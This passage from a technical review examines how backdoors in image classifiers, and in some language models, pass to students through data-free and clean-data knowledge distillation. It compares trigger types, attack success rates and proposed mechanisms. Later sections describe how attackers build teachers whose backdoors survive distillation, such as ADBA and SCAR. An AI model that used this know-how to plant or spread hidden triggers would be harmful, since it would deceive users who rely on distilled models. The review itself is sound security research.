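| DeepInversion images | 72.0 | 55.9 |

Under light pruning, using synthetic images from the adaptive version instead of real ones lowered accuracy by less than two points. Under heavy pruning, the drop was nine points, because image quality matters more when a network has more to relearn.

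Newer methods have mostly tried to make the generated images more varied. *Relation-Guided Adversarial Learning for Data-free Knowledge Transfer* (2024) trains its generator to produce images that vary within each class and are easy to confuse with other classes. Its student learns to reproduce both the teacher's output for each image and the relationships between images in the teacher's feature space.

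*Towards Effective Data-Free Knowledge Distillation via Diverse Diffusion Augmentation* (2024) keeps CMI's contrastive loss and memory bank. It argues that inversion alone cannot make images that are both diverse and close to the original distribution, so it adds a diffusion model to vary the inverted images. A diffusion model is a network that creates or alters images by removing noise in many small steps. Such models can produce far more natural images than inversion, but a pretrained one has learned from a large collection of real images. A method that uses one therefore doesn't need the teacher's data but still depends on other real images, and its results may depend on how well those images cover the teacher's task.

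*When Data-Free Knowledge Distillation Meets Non-Transferable Teacher* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) still counts CMI among the state-of-the-art methods, together with NAYER (Tran and colleagues, 2024). Both methods keep a memory bank of earlier images. The paper treats a generator trained on teacher–student disagreement as the basic framework of data-free distillation, and the batch-normalisation loss as an essential and common addition. The stored statistics come from all the teacher's training data, so if whoever trained it mixed in other images, the synthetic images will tend to imitate the mixture.

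## How often the backdoor reaches the student

An ordinary backdoor often survives data-free distillation, but whether it does depends on the trigger, the teacher and the distillation method. Most of the evidence comes from Hong and colleagues, who poisoned ten teachers with ten different triggers, distilled students from them without the training data, and distilled others on real images for comparison.

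The teachers were WRN-16-2 networks trained on CIFAR-10, and the students were WRN-16-1 networks, less than a third of the size. The data-free methods were ZSKT, CMI and single-image distillation with 10,000 patches. Clean-data distillation used 10,000 trigger-free CIFAR-10 images, a fifth of the training set.

Hong and colleagues took the settings of each attack from the paper that introduced it. They trained the teachers with published code from an earlier project on backdoor defence and selected them for accuracy on clean images. Nothing in this procedure was meant to help the backdoor survive distillation.

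### Ten triggers on CIFAR-10

The table gives Hong and colleagues' published results for ZSKT and clean-data distillation. Each cell contains clean accuracy, then ASR, both in per cent.

| Attack | Trigger | Teacher | ZSKT student | Clean-data student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (grid) | Small grid pattern in a corner | 92.1 / 99.9 | 71.9 / 96.9 | 74.6 / 4.3 |
| Trojan 3×3 | Square patch of 3 × 3 pixels | 93.4 / 98.7 | 80.9 / 96.8 | 72.9 / 1.7 |
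| Trojan watermark | Noise-like mark across the image | 93.8 / 100 | 82.7 / 93.9 | 77.5 / 11.1 |
| Blend | Faint second picture over the whole image | 93.9 / 99.7 | 77.0 / 74.4 | 78.0 / 4.3 |
| Trojan 8×8 | Square patch of 8 × 8 pixels | 93.7 / 99.6 | 80.5 / 57.2 | 75.2 / 9.3 |
| BadNets (square) | Small plain square in a corner | 93.4 / 97.8 | 80.8 / 37.8 | 76.2 / 9.1 |
| Clean-label | Pattern planted with the help of adversarial examples, labels unchanged | 91.2 / 94.3 | 76.8 / 17.5 | 69.4 / 2.1 |
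| $l_0$-invisible | Inconspicuous change to a limited number of pixels | 92.4 / 99.6 | 72.8 / 8.3 | 79.2 / 3.7 |
| $l_2$-invisible | Faint change to the whole image, limited in total size | 93.9 / 100 | 82.0 / 0.3 | 77.2 / 1.2 |
| Sig | Faint wave pattern across the image | 90.5 / 97.3 | 77.9 / 0.0 | 77.4 / 0.0 |

Under ZSKT, three triggers had an ASR above 90% in the student, and two more worked on over half of the images. Three others stayed below 10%. The teacher's ASR does not predict which triggers will transfer. For example, the $l_2$-invisible trigger worked on every test image in the teacher but on only 0.3% of them in the student.

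With clean-data distillation, the highest ASR was 11.1% and the average was 4.7%, compared with an average of 48.3% for the ZSKT students. Learning less from their teachers does not by itself explain the clean-data students' lower ASR, because their clean accuracy averaged only 2.5 points lower (75.8% against 78.3%). The clean-data students had low accuracy because they had few images, so the comparison is between two mediocre sets of students. A user with the full training set would get a better student.

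It is harder to tell whether the clean-data students picked up a trace of the backdoor. The 0.0% for Sig suggests that the triggered test set left out images of the target class, since a student with 77% accuracy would otherwise have classified many of them correctly. On the remaining images, a clean student with this accuracy would choose the target class about 2.5% of the time if it spread its errors evenly over the nine wrong classes. The Trojan watermark, the 8 × 8 patch and the BadNets square all scored around 10%, which is still a low success rate for an attacker. The trigger may hide part of the picture and cause more mistakes, or a weak version of the backdoor may have transferred. Testing a student distilled from a clean teacher with the same triggers would settle this, but the published tables do not include such a test.

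Small differences between the ZSKT results should also be treated with caution. Hong and colleagues give an undefended ASR of 96.9% for BadNets (grid) in their main comparison, but 87.8% in a separate table on the components of their defence, for the same dataset and distillation method. They repeated their defence experiments with three random seeds, but the tables don't show the spread, and each trigger has only one teacher. The gap between 97% and 0% is far too large to be chance variation between runs, but such variation could easily change the ranking of triggers with similar scores.

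In their poster for the paper, Hong and colleagues put the chance that the student ends up with a backdoor at "almost 100%". That figure fits the strongest triggers but not all ten triggers as a group.

### Which triggers fail to transfer

Hong and colleagues attribute the failures to the shape of the trigger. They say that triggers spread over the image, rather than confined to a small region, are not strong enough to transfer without data, and they name Sig, clean-label and $l_2$-invisible as examples. They also argue that the clean-label attack, which relies on adversarial examples, fails because the teacher's soft labels give the student smoother decision boundaries.

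The pattern has too many exceptions for trigger shape to explain it fully. Blend covers the entire image and still reached 74.4%. The Trojan watermark reached 93.9%, although Hong and colleagues call it a distributed trigger when they compare distillation methods. A small trigger does not guarantee transfer either. Both BadNets triggers sit in a corner, yet the grid scored 59 points higher than the square.

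The way the attacker trained the backdoor may explain some of the failures. Sig, like the clean-label attack, was designed to work without changing any labels, so the teacher is never trained on a dog image that carries the trigger and is labelled as a frog. These two attacks also produced the teachers with the lowest ASRs of the ten, 97.3% and 94.3%, so their backdoors may have been weaker from the start. Weakness in the teacher cannot be the only cause, because the $l_2$-invisible backdoor had a 100% ASR in the teacher and still vanished in the student.

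A later experiment shows that Sig can transfer if the attacker trains the teacher differently. Hong, Chen and colleagues, a different group from the 2023 study's, trained teachers to make their outputs and internal features on triggered images as different as possible from those on clean images. They again used CIFAR-10, but with images enlarged to 64 × 64 pixels and standard ResNet and VGG networks. They distilled the teachers with CMI, NAYER and DFQ. DFQ extends ZSKT with a batch-normalisation loss and a diversity term.

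With a ResNet-34 teacher and a ResNet-18 student, Sig reached an ASR of 99.9% under DFQ and 100% under the other two methods. Blend did equally well. The architecture, image size and distillation methods all changed along with the teacher's training, so the cause of this result is unclear. The result does show that a faint wave pattern can pass through data-free distillation.

These students acquired the backdoor but were also much less accurate than their teacher. The Sig teacher had a clean accuracy of 90.2%, and its students had 62.5% under DFQ, 65.8% under NAYER and 46.0% under CMI. A data-free user could not measure this loss because they would have no validation set.

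Some of the other students tested by Hong, Chen and colleagues had collapsed, so their ASR of 100% is no evidence of a working backdoor. These were the CMI and NAYER students with VGG networks and BadNets triggers. Their clean accuracy was exactly 10.0%, which is what a model scores on ten balanced classes when it gives every image the same label. If that label is the target class, the ASR is 100% with or without a trigger.

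DFQ produced usable students from the same VGG teachers. The grid trigger had an ASR of 100% in a student with 72.3% accuracy. The square trigger's ASR averaged 71.3% with a standard deviation of 48.8 points, so the backdoor must have transferred almost completely in some runs and barely in others. The square was also much less reliable than the grid under ZSKT in the 2023 experiments.

### Other methods, datasets and teachers

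The same trigger can fail with one distillation method and succeed with another. Of the ten triggers Hong and colleagues tested, between three and eight had an ASR above 90%, depending on the data-free method. ZSKT had the fewest, at three, so the table of ten triggers probably understates the risk for someone who uses CMI or single-image distillation.

The next table shows the individual results published for the other settings, again with WRN-16-1 students. The first two rows repeat the ZSKT results for comparison.

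| Method and dataset | Teacher | Trigger | Student accuracy | Student ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZSKT, CIFAR-10 | WRN-16-2 | BadNets (grid) | 71.9 | 96.9 |
| ZSKT, CIFAR-10 | WRN-16-2 | Trojan watermark | 82.7 | 93.9 |
| CMI, CIFAR-10 | WRN-16-2 | Trojan watermark | 89.1 | 99.0 |
| CMI, CIFAR-10 | WRN-16-2 | BadNets (square) | 88.3 | 95.9 |
| Single image, CIFAR-10 | WRN-16-2 | Trojan watermark | 82.3 | 100 |
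| Single image, CIFAR-10 | WRN-16-2 | BadNets (grid) | 79.8 | 99.6 |
| ZSKT, GTSRB | WRN-16-2 | BadNets (grid) | 87.0 | 99.5 |
| ZSKT, CIFAR-10 | WRN-40-2 | BadNets (grid) | 84.2 | 4.6 |
| ZSKT, CIFAR-10 | WRN-40-2 | Trojan watermark | 87.6 | 54.5 |

The student's attack success rate (ASR) for the BadNets square was 37.8% under ZSKT and 95.9% under CMI. The teacher's figures in that entry are suspect because they match the accuracy and ASR of the Trojan-watermark teacher, not those the paper reports elsewhere for the square. If the student's figures are right, changing only the distillation method can make a weak backdoor reliable.

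CMI's images look more natural than ZSKT's, but Hong and colleagues conclude that better image quality improves clean accuracy without removing the backdoor. The single-image results are the most surprising, because the student learns the backdoor almost perfectly from patches of an unrelated photograph, which contain no trigger and were made without the poisoned teacher.

#### Traffic signs and faces

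GTSRB contains photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes. All the triggers that Hong and colleagues tested on it passed to the student under ZSKT. For BadNets (grid), the ZSKT student's ASR was 99.5%, slightly higher than the teacher's 98.8%, while a student distilled on clean data had an ASR of 0.3%. The ZSKT student lost only about one point of accuracy, compared with 20 points for the same trigger on CIFAR-10.

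Hong and colleagues suggest that the cause is the simplicity of the data, though this is a conjecture based on two datasets. Photographs of one kind of sign look much alike and show it from almost the same angle. A network needs few features to recognise them, which leaves more room for the trigger's features. ZSKT's generator would then rely more on the trigger.

The settings also differed for GTSRB, where the researchers stopped matching attention maps and lowered the temperature to 0.5, which sharpens the teacher's probabilities instead of flattening them. They picked the temperature that gave the best clean accuracy, so a user without labelled images could not have found it the same way. These changes may partly explain the higher transfer rate on GTSRB.

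A test on PubFig, a collection of photographs of public figures, used a larger teacher (ResNet-34) and student (ResNet-18). The Trojan watermark's ASR approached 88.6% after 10,000 epochs, when the student's clean accuracy was 87.1%. Hong and colleagues report no other trigger for PubFig and no clean-data student for comparison. Their released code supports CIFAR-10 and GTSRB but not PubFig, which makes this result harder to check.

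#### A deeper teacher

Replacing the WRN-16-2 teacher with the deeper WRN-40-2 reduced backdoor transfer on CIFAR-10. The transfer rate for BadNets (grid) fell from 96.9% to 4.6%, about the same as the 4.7% from distilling the deeper teacher with clean data. The rate for the Trojan watermark fell from 93.9% to 54.5%.

The paper's table labels the teacher for the 54.5% result as a WRN-16-2, apparently a misprint. The teacher's clean accuracy is 94.5%, the same as that of the WRN-40-2 in the row above, whereas the WRN-16-2 with this trigger has 93.8% everywhere else. The text also describes the table as comparing the two architectures for both triggers.

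The deeper teacher's students were more accurate than the shallow teacher's, by 12 points for BadNets (grid) and 5 for the watermark. They therefore learned more of the clean task and less of the backdoor. ZSKT also beat clean-data distillation by 12 and 16 points, apparently because 10,000 images were too few to transfer what the deeper teacher had learned.

The evidence is too limited to treat depth as protection. WRN-40-2 has about three times as many weights as WRN-16-2, so the experiment does not separate depth from size, and it covers only two triggers with one teacher each. The PubFig teacher was much larger than either and passed on its backdoor at 88.6%, though on a different dataset and after far longer training. With the deeper CIFAR-10 teacher, the watermark still worked on more than half of the images, which is enough for an attacker who can try more than once.

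### Replications and larger models

The 2023 experiments used small models and, except for one PubFig run, small images. No one appears to have independently repeated the ten-trigger comparison with ordinary poisoned teachers, or to have measured data-free transfer at ImageNet scale or with vision transformers, a newer type of classifier that processes an image as a sequence of patches.

An earlier study of backdoors used as watermarks had a more reassuring result for the user. Some owners plant a backdoor in their own model so that, if a suspicious model responds to the secret trigger, they can argue that it is a stolen copy. In *Defending against Model Stealing via Verifying Embedded External Features* (2021), researchers copied a watermarked model by data-free distillation and then tried to reconstruct the trigger from the copy. The reconstructed pattern no longer matched the real trigger,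 and they concluded that such watermarks do little against this kind of theft.

This result conflicts with the later ones less than it seems to. About half of the triggers in the 2023 study faded under ZSKT, so a watermark with one trigger may well fade too. Failing to reconstruct a trigger is also weaker evidence than a low ASR, because the search can fail even when the backdoor works. The two studies show how much a conclusion can depend on the researchers' choice of trigger.

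The nearest comparison between convolutional networks and transformers also comes from watermark research. *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks* (2025) reports how often copies of watermarked models still gave trigger images the labels the owner had chosen. When the triggers were pictures unrelated to the task, a copied transformer did so for 87.5% and 96.5% of them under two watermarking methods, compared with 30.5% and 40.5% for a copied ResNet. When the triggers were ordinary images with added content, which is closer to a backdoor patch, no copy of either type exceeded 8.5%. These results cannot replace a data-free test, because people who copy models often have real images to send to them, but they give no reason to expect transformers to be safer.

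The closest result for larger images is from Wang and Zhao, who transferred backdoors on a 50-class version of ImageNet. They built their teachers to transfer backdoors and distilled on real images.

Outside image classification, even distillation on real data can pass on a standard backdoor. *GraphIP-Bench* (2026) retested a watermark for graph neural networks, which classify linked items such as papers that cite one another. The student had the same architecture as the teacher and learned from its softened outputs on half of the test items. The watermark reached a median of 100% in the student on PubMed, a citation network, but 0.0% in all five runs on CiteSeer, another citation network, although the teacher had learned it perfectly there. The low ASRs of clean-data distillation on CIFAR-10 may therefore not carry over to other kinds of data.

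### Servers that distil clients' models

*DENSE* (2021) is a federated method in which a server distils its clients' models without their data, using a single round of communication. The server trains a generator with the clients' models as a group, then distils the group into a global model on the generated images. *Provable Sparse Inversion and Token Relabel Enhanced One-shot Federated Learning with ViTs* (2026) extends the approach to vision transformers.

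The results for a single poisoned teacher do not show how much influence one malicious client would have among many honest ones. Suppose the server averages the logits of ten clients with equal weights. On a triggered image, nine honest models give the true class a logit of 6 and the target class 0, while the poisoned model does the reverse. The averages are 5.4 for the true class and 0.6 for the target class, so the image is still classified correctly. To change the prediction, the poisoned model would have to raise its target logit above 54. A malicious client could train its model to do this, but a server that checks for extreme outputs might detect it.

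No known study measures backdoor transfer when a server distills clients' models without data. Hong and colleagues list groups of federated teachers as an open question. The closest evidence comes from *Distributed Backdoor Attack Against Knowledge Distillation-Based Federated Learning* (2026), which reports high attack success rates in federated systems that rely on distillation, including systems whose clients have different architectures. The attack also withstood aggregation rules meant to limit the influence of malicious clients. However, these systems aren't necessarily data-free, and with a shared set of real images the student would learn from different inputs.

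A backdoor can also spread from the server to the clients, even when all the clients are honest. *Foundation Models in Federated Learning* (2024) describes an attacker who compromises a foundation model, a large pretrained model that the server uses to generate synthetic data. The clients initialise their own models with these data and acquire the backdoor before federated training begins. The later exchange of knowledge through the server reinforces it.

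## Why the backdoor passes without the trigger being supplied

A student learns only from pairs of inputs and teacher outputs. If a clean teacher and a poisoned teacher give the same outputs on every image in a fixed distillation set, they also give the same loss and gradients, so they produce the same student from the same starting weights. A backdoor can therefore pass to the student only if it changes the teacher's outputs on at least some distillation inputs. These inputs need not contain the trigger, and the teacher need not assign them to the target class, because a shift in its probabilities is enough.

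Clean images rarely cause such a shift, because the attacker trained the teacher to behave normally on them. The same seems to hold for language models. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025), existing backdoors worked about 20% of the time in the teachers but less than 6% of the time in students distilled on clean text.

Hong, Chen and colleagues varied the distillation inputs while keeping the teacher's hidden behaviour fixed. Their teacher classified CIFAR-10 photographs normally but gave every image of a digit the same preset label. A student distilled on real CIFAR-10 images gave that label to 30% of the digits, and a student distilled on both CIFAR-10 and digit images gave it to 100%. The 30% may not be partial transfer, because a student that has never seen digits must still put them in some class, and the comparison did not include a student distilled from a clean teacher.

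The teacher does not have to be poisoned for the student to learn a backdoor. In *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*, Ma (2025) put the trigger on images altered so that a clean teacher already assigned them to the target class. The student learned to associate the trigger with that class.

In data-free distillation, nobody deliberately adds images containing the trigger. Hong and colleagues propose two ways in which surrogate data could still pass the backdoor to the student. A generator trained to find inputs on which the teacher and student disagree may produce trigger-like inputs, or the teacher's soft labels on unrelated images may already contain traces of the backdoor.

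### A generator that searches for disagreement

Both ZSKT and CMI reward the generator for disagreement between teacher and student. Hong and colleagues write a generated input as $x_0 + \delta$, where $x_0$ is an input that the teacher does not assign to the target class and $\delta$ is a small change. They assume that the student has no backdoor yet, so that adding the trigger $\delta_t$ leaves its output unchanged: $S(x_0+\delta_t) = S(x_0)$. It follows that

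$$D_{KL}\big(T(x_0+\delta_t)\,\|\,S(x_0+\delta_t)\big) = D_{KL}\big(T(x_0+\delta_t)\,\|\,S(x_0)\big) \ge D_{KL}\big(T(x_0)\,\|\,S(x_0)\big)$$

The equality only substitutes one student output for the other. The inequality is the claim that the trigger moves the teacher's output away from the student's. Adding the trigger therefore helps a generator maximise the disagreement between them.

Suppose there are three classes, the second is the target, and the student has learned to match the teacher on a clean image. The table shows what happens when the trigger is added and, for comparison, an ordinary mistake by the student on another image.

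| Input | Teacher's output | Student's output | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) | (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) | 0 |
| Same image with the trigger | (0.02, 0.96, 0.02) | (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) | 2.74 |
| Another image, which the student gets wrong | (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) | (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) | 2.46 |

Nearly all of the 2.74 nats come from the target class, which contributes $0.96 \ln(0.96/0.05) \approx 2.84$. The other two classes subtract about 0.09.

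The inequality does not hold for every student. If the student wrongly outputs (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) for the clean image, adding the trigger lowers the divergence from 2.46 to 0.03, because the teacher's triggered output is close to the student's wrong one. The argument applies only when the student's output is closer to the teacher's clean output than to its triggered one, which should happen more often as distillation proceeds.

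Even then, the argument shows only that the generator's loss rewards finding the trigger, not how likely the generator is to find it. Hong and colleagues conclude that the probability of landing close to the trigger is greater than zero, which is also true of random guessing. A 3 × 3 patch in a colour image has 27 values. If each value could only be fully dark or fully bright, a random patch would match the trigger about once in 134 million tries.

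A generator does better than guessing only if the gradient leads it towards the trigger. For that to happen, the teacher's output must start moving towards the target class when only part of the trigger is present. The trigger also competes with the student's ordinary mistakes, which can produce almost as much disagreement with the teacher, as the table shows. These mistakes become rarer as the student improves, while the disagreement over the trigger remains until the generator finds it. The risk should therefore grow during training, though the inequality does not establish this.

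### How easily a search finds the trigger

The best evidence on this comes from untargeted adversarial attacks, which make small changes to an image until the model assigns it to any wrong class. Mu, Niu and colleagues (2022) ran such attacks on clean and poisoned models in *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*. The clean CIFAR-10 models spread the altered images evenly over the wrong classes, which would put about 11% in each. The poisoned models assigned more than 40% to the backdoor's target class.

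The altered images also produced internal features close to those of triggered images. Mu and colleagues suspect that an attack can easily activate the neurons that serve the backdoor. *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2024) reports the same similarity and offers the same explanation.

For linear classifiers, Mu and colleagues prove a bound on how far the adversarial change points in the direction of the trigger. If the classifier separates its clean training images by a wide margin, the component along the trigger makes up at least

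$$\frac{\sqrt{2}-1}{\sqrt{(\sqrt{2}-1)^2+1}} \approx 0.38$$

of the length of the change. For a random change to a CIFAR-sized image, with its 3,072 values, the typical figure is about 0.02. A linear classifier always has a slope towards the trigger, however, so the theorem leaves open the harder case of a network whose backdoor stays silent until most of the pattern is present.

In a newer study, *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) found a much weaker effect. They attacked poisoned transformers trained on CIFAR-100, where an even spread would put about 1% of altered images in each wrong class. In models poisoned with the Blended trigger, 0.2% landed in the target class, compared with 0.6% to 0.8% for a visible Trojan patch. For WaNet, which warps the image slightly, the figure was 1.9% to 4.1%, but other classes received similar shares. Their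 results for CIFAR-10 were closer to the earlier finding, and they conclude that the bias towards the target class is largely confined to datasets with few classes.

Unlike a generator, these attacks may only make changes too small to notice. Karayalçin and colleagues think this is why the attacks found faint triggers more often than visible ones. Under ZSKT, however, the visible 3 × 3 patch passed to the student almost intact, while the faint $l_2$-invisible trigger vanished. A generator has no limit on how much it may change, so it can produce a visible patch. Results from adversarial attacks therefore show that a search can lead to a backdoor, but they do not reliably predict which backdoors a generator will find.

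A generator also starts from noise rather than a photograph, but this may not prevent it from producing trigger-like patterns, at least in a small network. *CatchBackdoor* (2021) describes a search on a poisoned MNIST classifier that began with random noise, which the network labelled as a 2. As the search went on, a pattern like the trigger emerged, and the most active neurons were the same as in a search that began with a real digit. However, that search was built to expose backdoors, whereas ZSKT's generator can raise its objective in many ways that don't involve the trigger.

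The detector in *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks* (2020) also starts from a noise image, which it changes to make inner neurons respond as strongly as possible. It relies on some neurons in a poisoned network reaching unusually high activations. The activation term in DAFL's loss could draw its generator towards a backdoor in a similar way, but Hong and colleagues did not test DAFL.

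The generator also doesn't need to reproduce the attacker's exact pattern. *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken* (2020) reports alternative triggers that worked as well as the original or better. The generator can therefore find a working trigger more easily, because there are many of them. Alternative triggers also make transfer harder to measure, because ASR is measured with the attacker's own trigger. A student that learned an alternative trigger but doesn't respond to the attacker's may have a low ASR and still contain a usable backdoor.

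### The pull of the stored statistics

CMI's generator has a second reason to approach the trigger, because the statistics that its batch-normalisation loss matches come partly from triggered images.

Suppose a channel has a mean activation of 0 on clean images and 5 on triggered ones, with a variance of 1 in each group. If 10% of the training images carry the trigger, the stored mean is 0.5 and the stored variance is 3.25. A synthetic batch that behaves like clean images has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so this channel adds 0.5 + 2.25 = 2.75 to the loss. Activating the channel strongly in a tenth of the images would correct both the mean and the variance, while activating it slightly in every image would correct only the mean.

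Hong, Chen and colleagues argue that the batch-normalisation loss and the search for disagreement work together. The loss draws the images towards the teacher's mixed training data, and the disagreement term favours the part of that data the student has not yet learned. They tested this on the teacher with the preset label for digits by removing the batch-normalisation loss from CMI and NAYER.

| Method | Digits given the preset label | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
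|---|---|---|
| CMI | 76.1% | 34.0% |
| CMI without the batch-normalisation loss | 14.7% | 36.0% |
| NAYER | 97.9% | 49.4% |
| NAYER without the batch-normalisation loss | 8.0% | 39.1% |

Without the loss, the hidden behaviour fell to about the 10% expected by chance. This is the clearest available evidence that the way a method makes its images can determine whether hidden behaviour passes to the student. All four students were far less accurate than their teacher (91.1%), but a general failure to learn cannot explain the lower transfer, since CMI's accuracy did not fall.

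The synthetic images support the same conclusion. When the teacher had a hidden response to the Sig or Blended trigger, CMI's images visibly mixed ordinary CIFAR-10 content with features of the trigger. Hong and colleagues, whose teachers had ordinary backdoors, could not see the original triggers in their synthetic images.

The difference may lie in how the teachers were trained. Hong, Chen and colleagues trained their teachers on batches in which half the images were poisoned, whereas 10% of the images were poisoned in the 2023 study. Their training also pushed the clean and poisoned halves apart, which distorts the stored statistics more and increases the disagreement available to the generator. But this separation may not be necessary. In a toy version with two-dimensional points and three classes, a teacher trained with only the two ordinary loss terms, one for the clean task and one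 for the target class, also passed its hidden behaviour to the student.

The stored batch-normalisation statistics cannot be the whole explanation for ordinary backdoors. ZSKT does not use them and still passed on several triggers, and single-image distillation, which also has no batch-normalisation loss, passed on the Trojan watermark completely. The statistics might help to explain why the BadNets square transferred much better with CMI.

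### Soft labels on unrelated images

Single-image distillation makes its patches without a generator or the teacher, so if a backdoor passes to the student this way, the information must be in the teacher's outputs.

A linear student that matches its teacher on enough varied inputs matches it on all inputs, including triggered ones it never saw. But a backdoor in a deep network can stay hidden on clean images because many of the network's units respond only above a threshold.

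Suppose a unit in the teacher measures how closely an input resembles the trigger, from 0 to 1. Above 0.5, it adds 20 × (resemblance − 0.5) to the target class's logit, so a full trigger adds 10. A clean photograph with a resemblance of 0.2 adds nothing, so training on its soft label cannot teach the student anything about the unit. A patch of unrelated texture with a resemblance of 0.6 adds 2, which raises the target class's probability in the soft label.

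Suppose the patch's logits would be 2, 0 and 0 without the unit, and the second class is the target. The unit changes them to 2, 2 and 0, which raises the target's probability from 0.11 to 0.47. A student without the unit has a loss of 0.42 nats on this patch, and training will adjust its weights to reduce that loss. Repeated over thousands of patches that resemble the trigger to different degrees, this can teach the student to associate the texture with the target class. A full trigger would then be a stronger version of the same texture. Asano and Saeed's student models extrapolated in a similar way from patches to normal classes.

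The same example shows why the teacher's confidence may matter. If a clean photograph has the same resemblance of 0.6 but logits of 10, 0 and 0 before the unit acts, the target's probability rises only from 0.00005 to 0.0003. The loss is about 0.0004 nats, roughly a thousandth of the loss on the patch. The teacher's backdoor unit is as active as it was on the patch, but the confident prediction almost hides its effect.

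Hong and colleagues suggest that the teacher's low confidence may explain why the backdoor passes through both kinds of surrogate data. The teacher tends to be less certain about synthetic or unrelated images than about real ones from the task, and they suggest that some of the images it is uncertain about activate the same neurons as triggered images. They did not test the effect of confidence on its own, for instance by removing the images the teacher was least certain about and measuring the ASR again. The explanation seems to fit patches of unrelated photographs better than ZSKT's images, on which an ordinary teacher was fairly confident.

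An experiment on language models separates the effect of the soft labels from that of the inputs. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained teachers to refuse any request that contained a trigger. Students trained on responses sampled from the teacher for Dolly, a public set of prompts, refused 1.1% of triggered requests on average. Students trained to match the teacher's probabilities on the same prompts refused 57.5%.

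The choice of prompts also mattered. Students that matched the teacher's probabilities on prompts about number sequences refused only 5.0% of triggered requests. The trigger in these tests consisted of common words from the distillation text, such as "name" and "many", so ordinary Dolly prompts would often have contained part of it. Number prompts probably contained less of it, which would explain the difference. This fits the explanation for image patches, in which an input that partly resembles the trigger affects the teacher's probabilities.

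### A test for traces of the trigger

Hong and colleagues also tried to measure directly whether surrogate images bring out the backdoor. For each poisoned teacher, they trained a logistic-regression classifier to distinguish the teacher's logits for triggered images from those for clean images, using 9,000 triggered and 10,000 clean images from the CIFAR-10 test set. They then ran the surrogate images through the teacher and measured the share that the classifier flagged as triggered, which they call the plausible poison ratio.

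They compared the Trojan watermark, which passes to the student with every data-free method they tried, with the $l_0$-invisible trigger, their example of one that fails. Among patches from the single photograph, the ratio was three to four times as high for the watermark. This supports the idea that the teacher can respond to unrelated images much as it does to triggered ones, and that the similarity is greater for a trigger that transfers. They also note that the watermark looks like random noise, which altered patches of a photograph might resemble by chance.

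There was no clear pattern for synthetic images. Hong and colleagues say the cause is probably more complicated there and leave it to future work. Their measurement therefore does not support the synthetic-image route, which is the one for which they derived an inequality.

The test also cannot establish whether unrelated images activate the backdoor, because it uses only the teacher's ten final logits. If the target class is "frog", for example, a patch of green leaves may be flagged because it resembles a frog image, even if it doesn't activate the backdoor. Running the same patches through a clean teacher would show how often this happens, but the comparison covers only two poisoned teachers. A difference between two triggers may also reflect how well each classifier separated its own training examples.

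### Few channels and simple data

The backdoor may also pass because of how it activates the network. In the deep layers, ordinary images activate many different channels, whereas a trigger strongly activates just a few. An input only has to affect those few channels to behave like a triggered image, so it is more likely to do so by accident.

Hong and colleagues found some support for this when they shuffled the channels in the teacher's last layers. Clean images usually lost their original prediction, because it depended on many channels, but triggered images tended to keep theirs. Some synthetic images behaved like the triggered ones. This is better evidence for the generator route than the plausible poison ratio, although it does not show that the student learned the backdoor from those images.

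Karayalçin and colleagues found that backdoors in vision transformers correspond to a single direction in the network's activations. They computed this direction by subtracting the activations for clean images from those for the same images with the trigger, then averaging the differences. Adding the direction to the activations of clean images sent 93.7% of them to the target class, averaged over 33 poisoned models. Removing it from the weights reduced the average attack success rate from 97.7% to 6.7% and lowered clean accuracy by less than one point. The images in the first test did not contain the trigger, so any input that produces the right activations should also activate the backdoor.

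Less precise disturbances may be enough to activate the backdoor. *BAN* (2024) applied increasing noise to the neurons of a poisoned ResNet-18, and the network assigned more and more images from every class to the target class. Strange inputs might have a similar effect, but the study disturbed only the neurons.

A backdoor can depend on a small set of channels or a single direction, which helps explain how it can pass without its trigger. Karayalçin and colleagues found such a direction for nearly every attack they examined, so its existence does not explain why some triggers pass and others fail.

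Hong and colleagues suggest that every trigger they tested passed on traffic signs because the data are simple, which is harder to assess. The adversarial attacks on transformers found the target class less often with 100 classes than with ten, but the traffic-sign data have 43 classes, so the number of classes cannot be the deciding factor for data-free distillation. The variety of images within each class may matter, but no experiment has changed it while holding the network, the trigger and the distillation method fixed.

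The direction that Karayalçin and colleagues extract would allow a sharper test. Researchers who planted the backdoor could record how strongly each surrogate image activates that direction in the teacher, and compare these activations with the student's ASR across many triggers and distillation methods. Removing the most active images before distillation would show whether they are the ones that carry the backdoor.

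## Teachers built to pass on a backdoor

Distilling on clean, real images of the task instead of surrogate data mostly stops ordinary backdoors from reaching the student. In the ten-trigger comparison on CIFAR-10, students distilled on clean images had an average ASR of 4.7%. But the attacker controls the teacher's training, and since 2021 several groups have built teachers whose backdoors survive distillation on clean images.

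A backdoor passes to the student only if it changes the teacher's outputs on the images used for distillation, and an ordinary trigger never appears in a clean distillation set. The attacker can get around this by making the backdoor slightly shift the teacher's outputs on ordinary images, or by choosing a trigger that those images already contain.

### Training against a simulated student

*Anti-Distillation Backdoor Attacks* (2021) introduced ADBA, which it describes as the first backdoor attack designed to survive distillation. The attacker cannot see how the user will distil the teacher, so while training the teacher, the attacker simulates distillation with a stand-in student to check whether the backdoor would pass to it. The attacker also optimises the trigger instead of fixing it in advance.

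The stand-in student does not have to match the real one closely. ADBA's attack success rate averaged 95.9% on MNIST, 94.8% on CIFAR-10 and 90.2% on GTSRB across students with several different architectures. It averaged 91.7% on MNIST and 92.4% on CIFAR-10 when the user's distillation settings varied.

*Taught Well Learned Ill* presents a later attack, SCAR, that also trains against a simulated student. But SCAR's backdoor stays dormant in the teacher and activates only in the student, even when the user distils on clean data.

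### Triggers that fool clean models

ADBA's high success rates may have a simpler explanation. Some image changes fool classifiers that have no backdoor at all. A universal adversarial perturbation is a single pattern $v$ that makes a clean model misclassify most images when someone adds it to them. With $k(x)$ for the class that the model predicts, the definition is

$$\Pr_x\big[k(x+v) \neq k(x)\big] \ge 1-\delta, \qquad \|v\|_p \le \varepsilon$$

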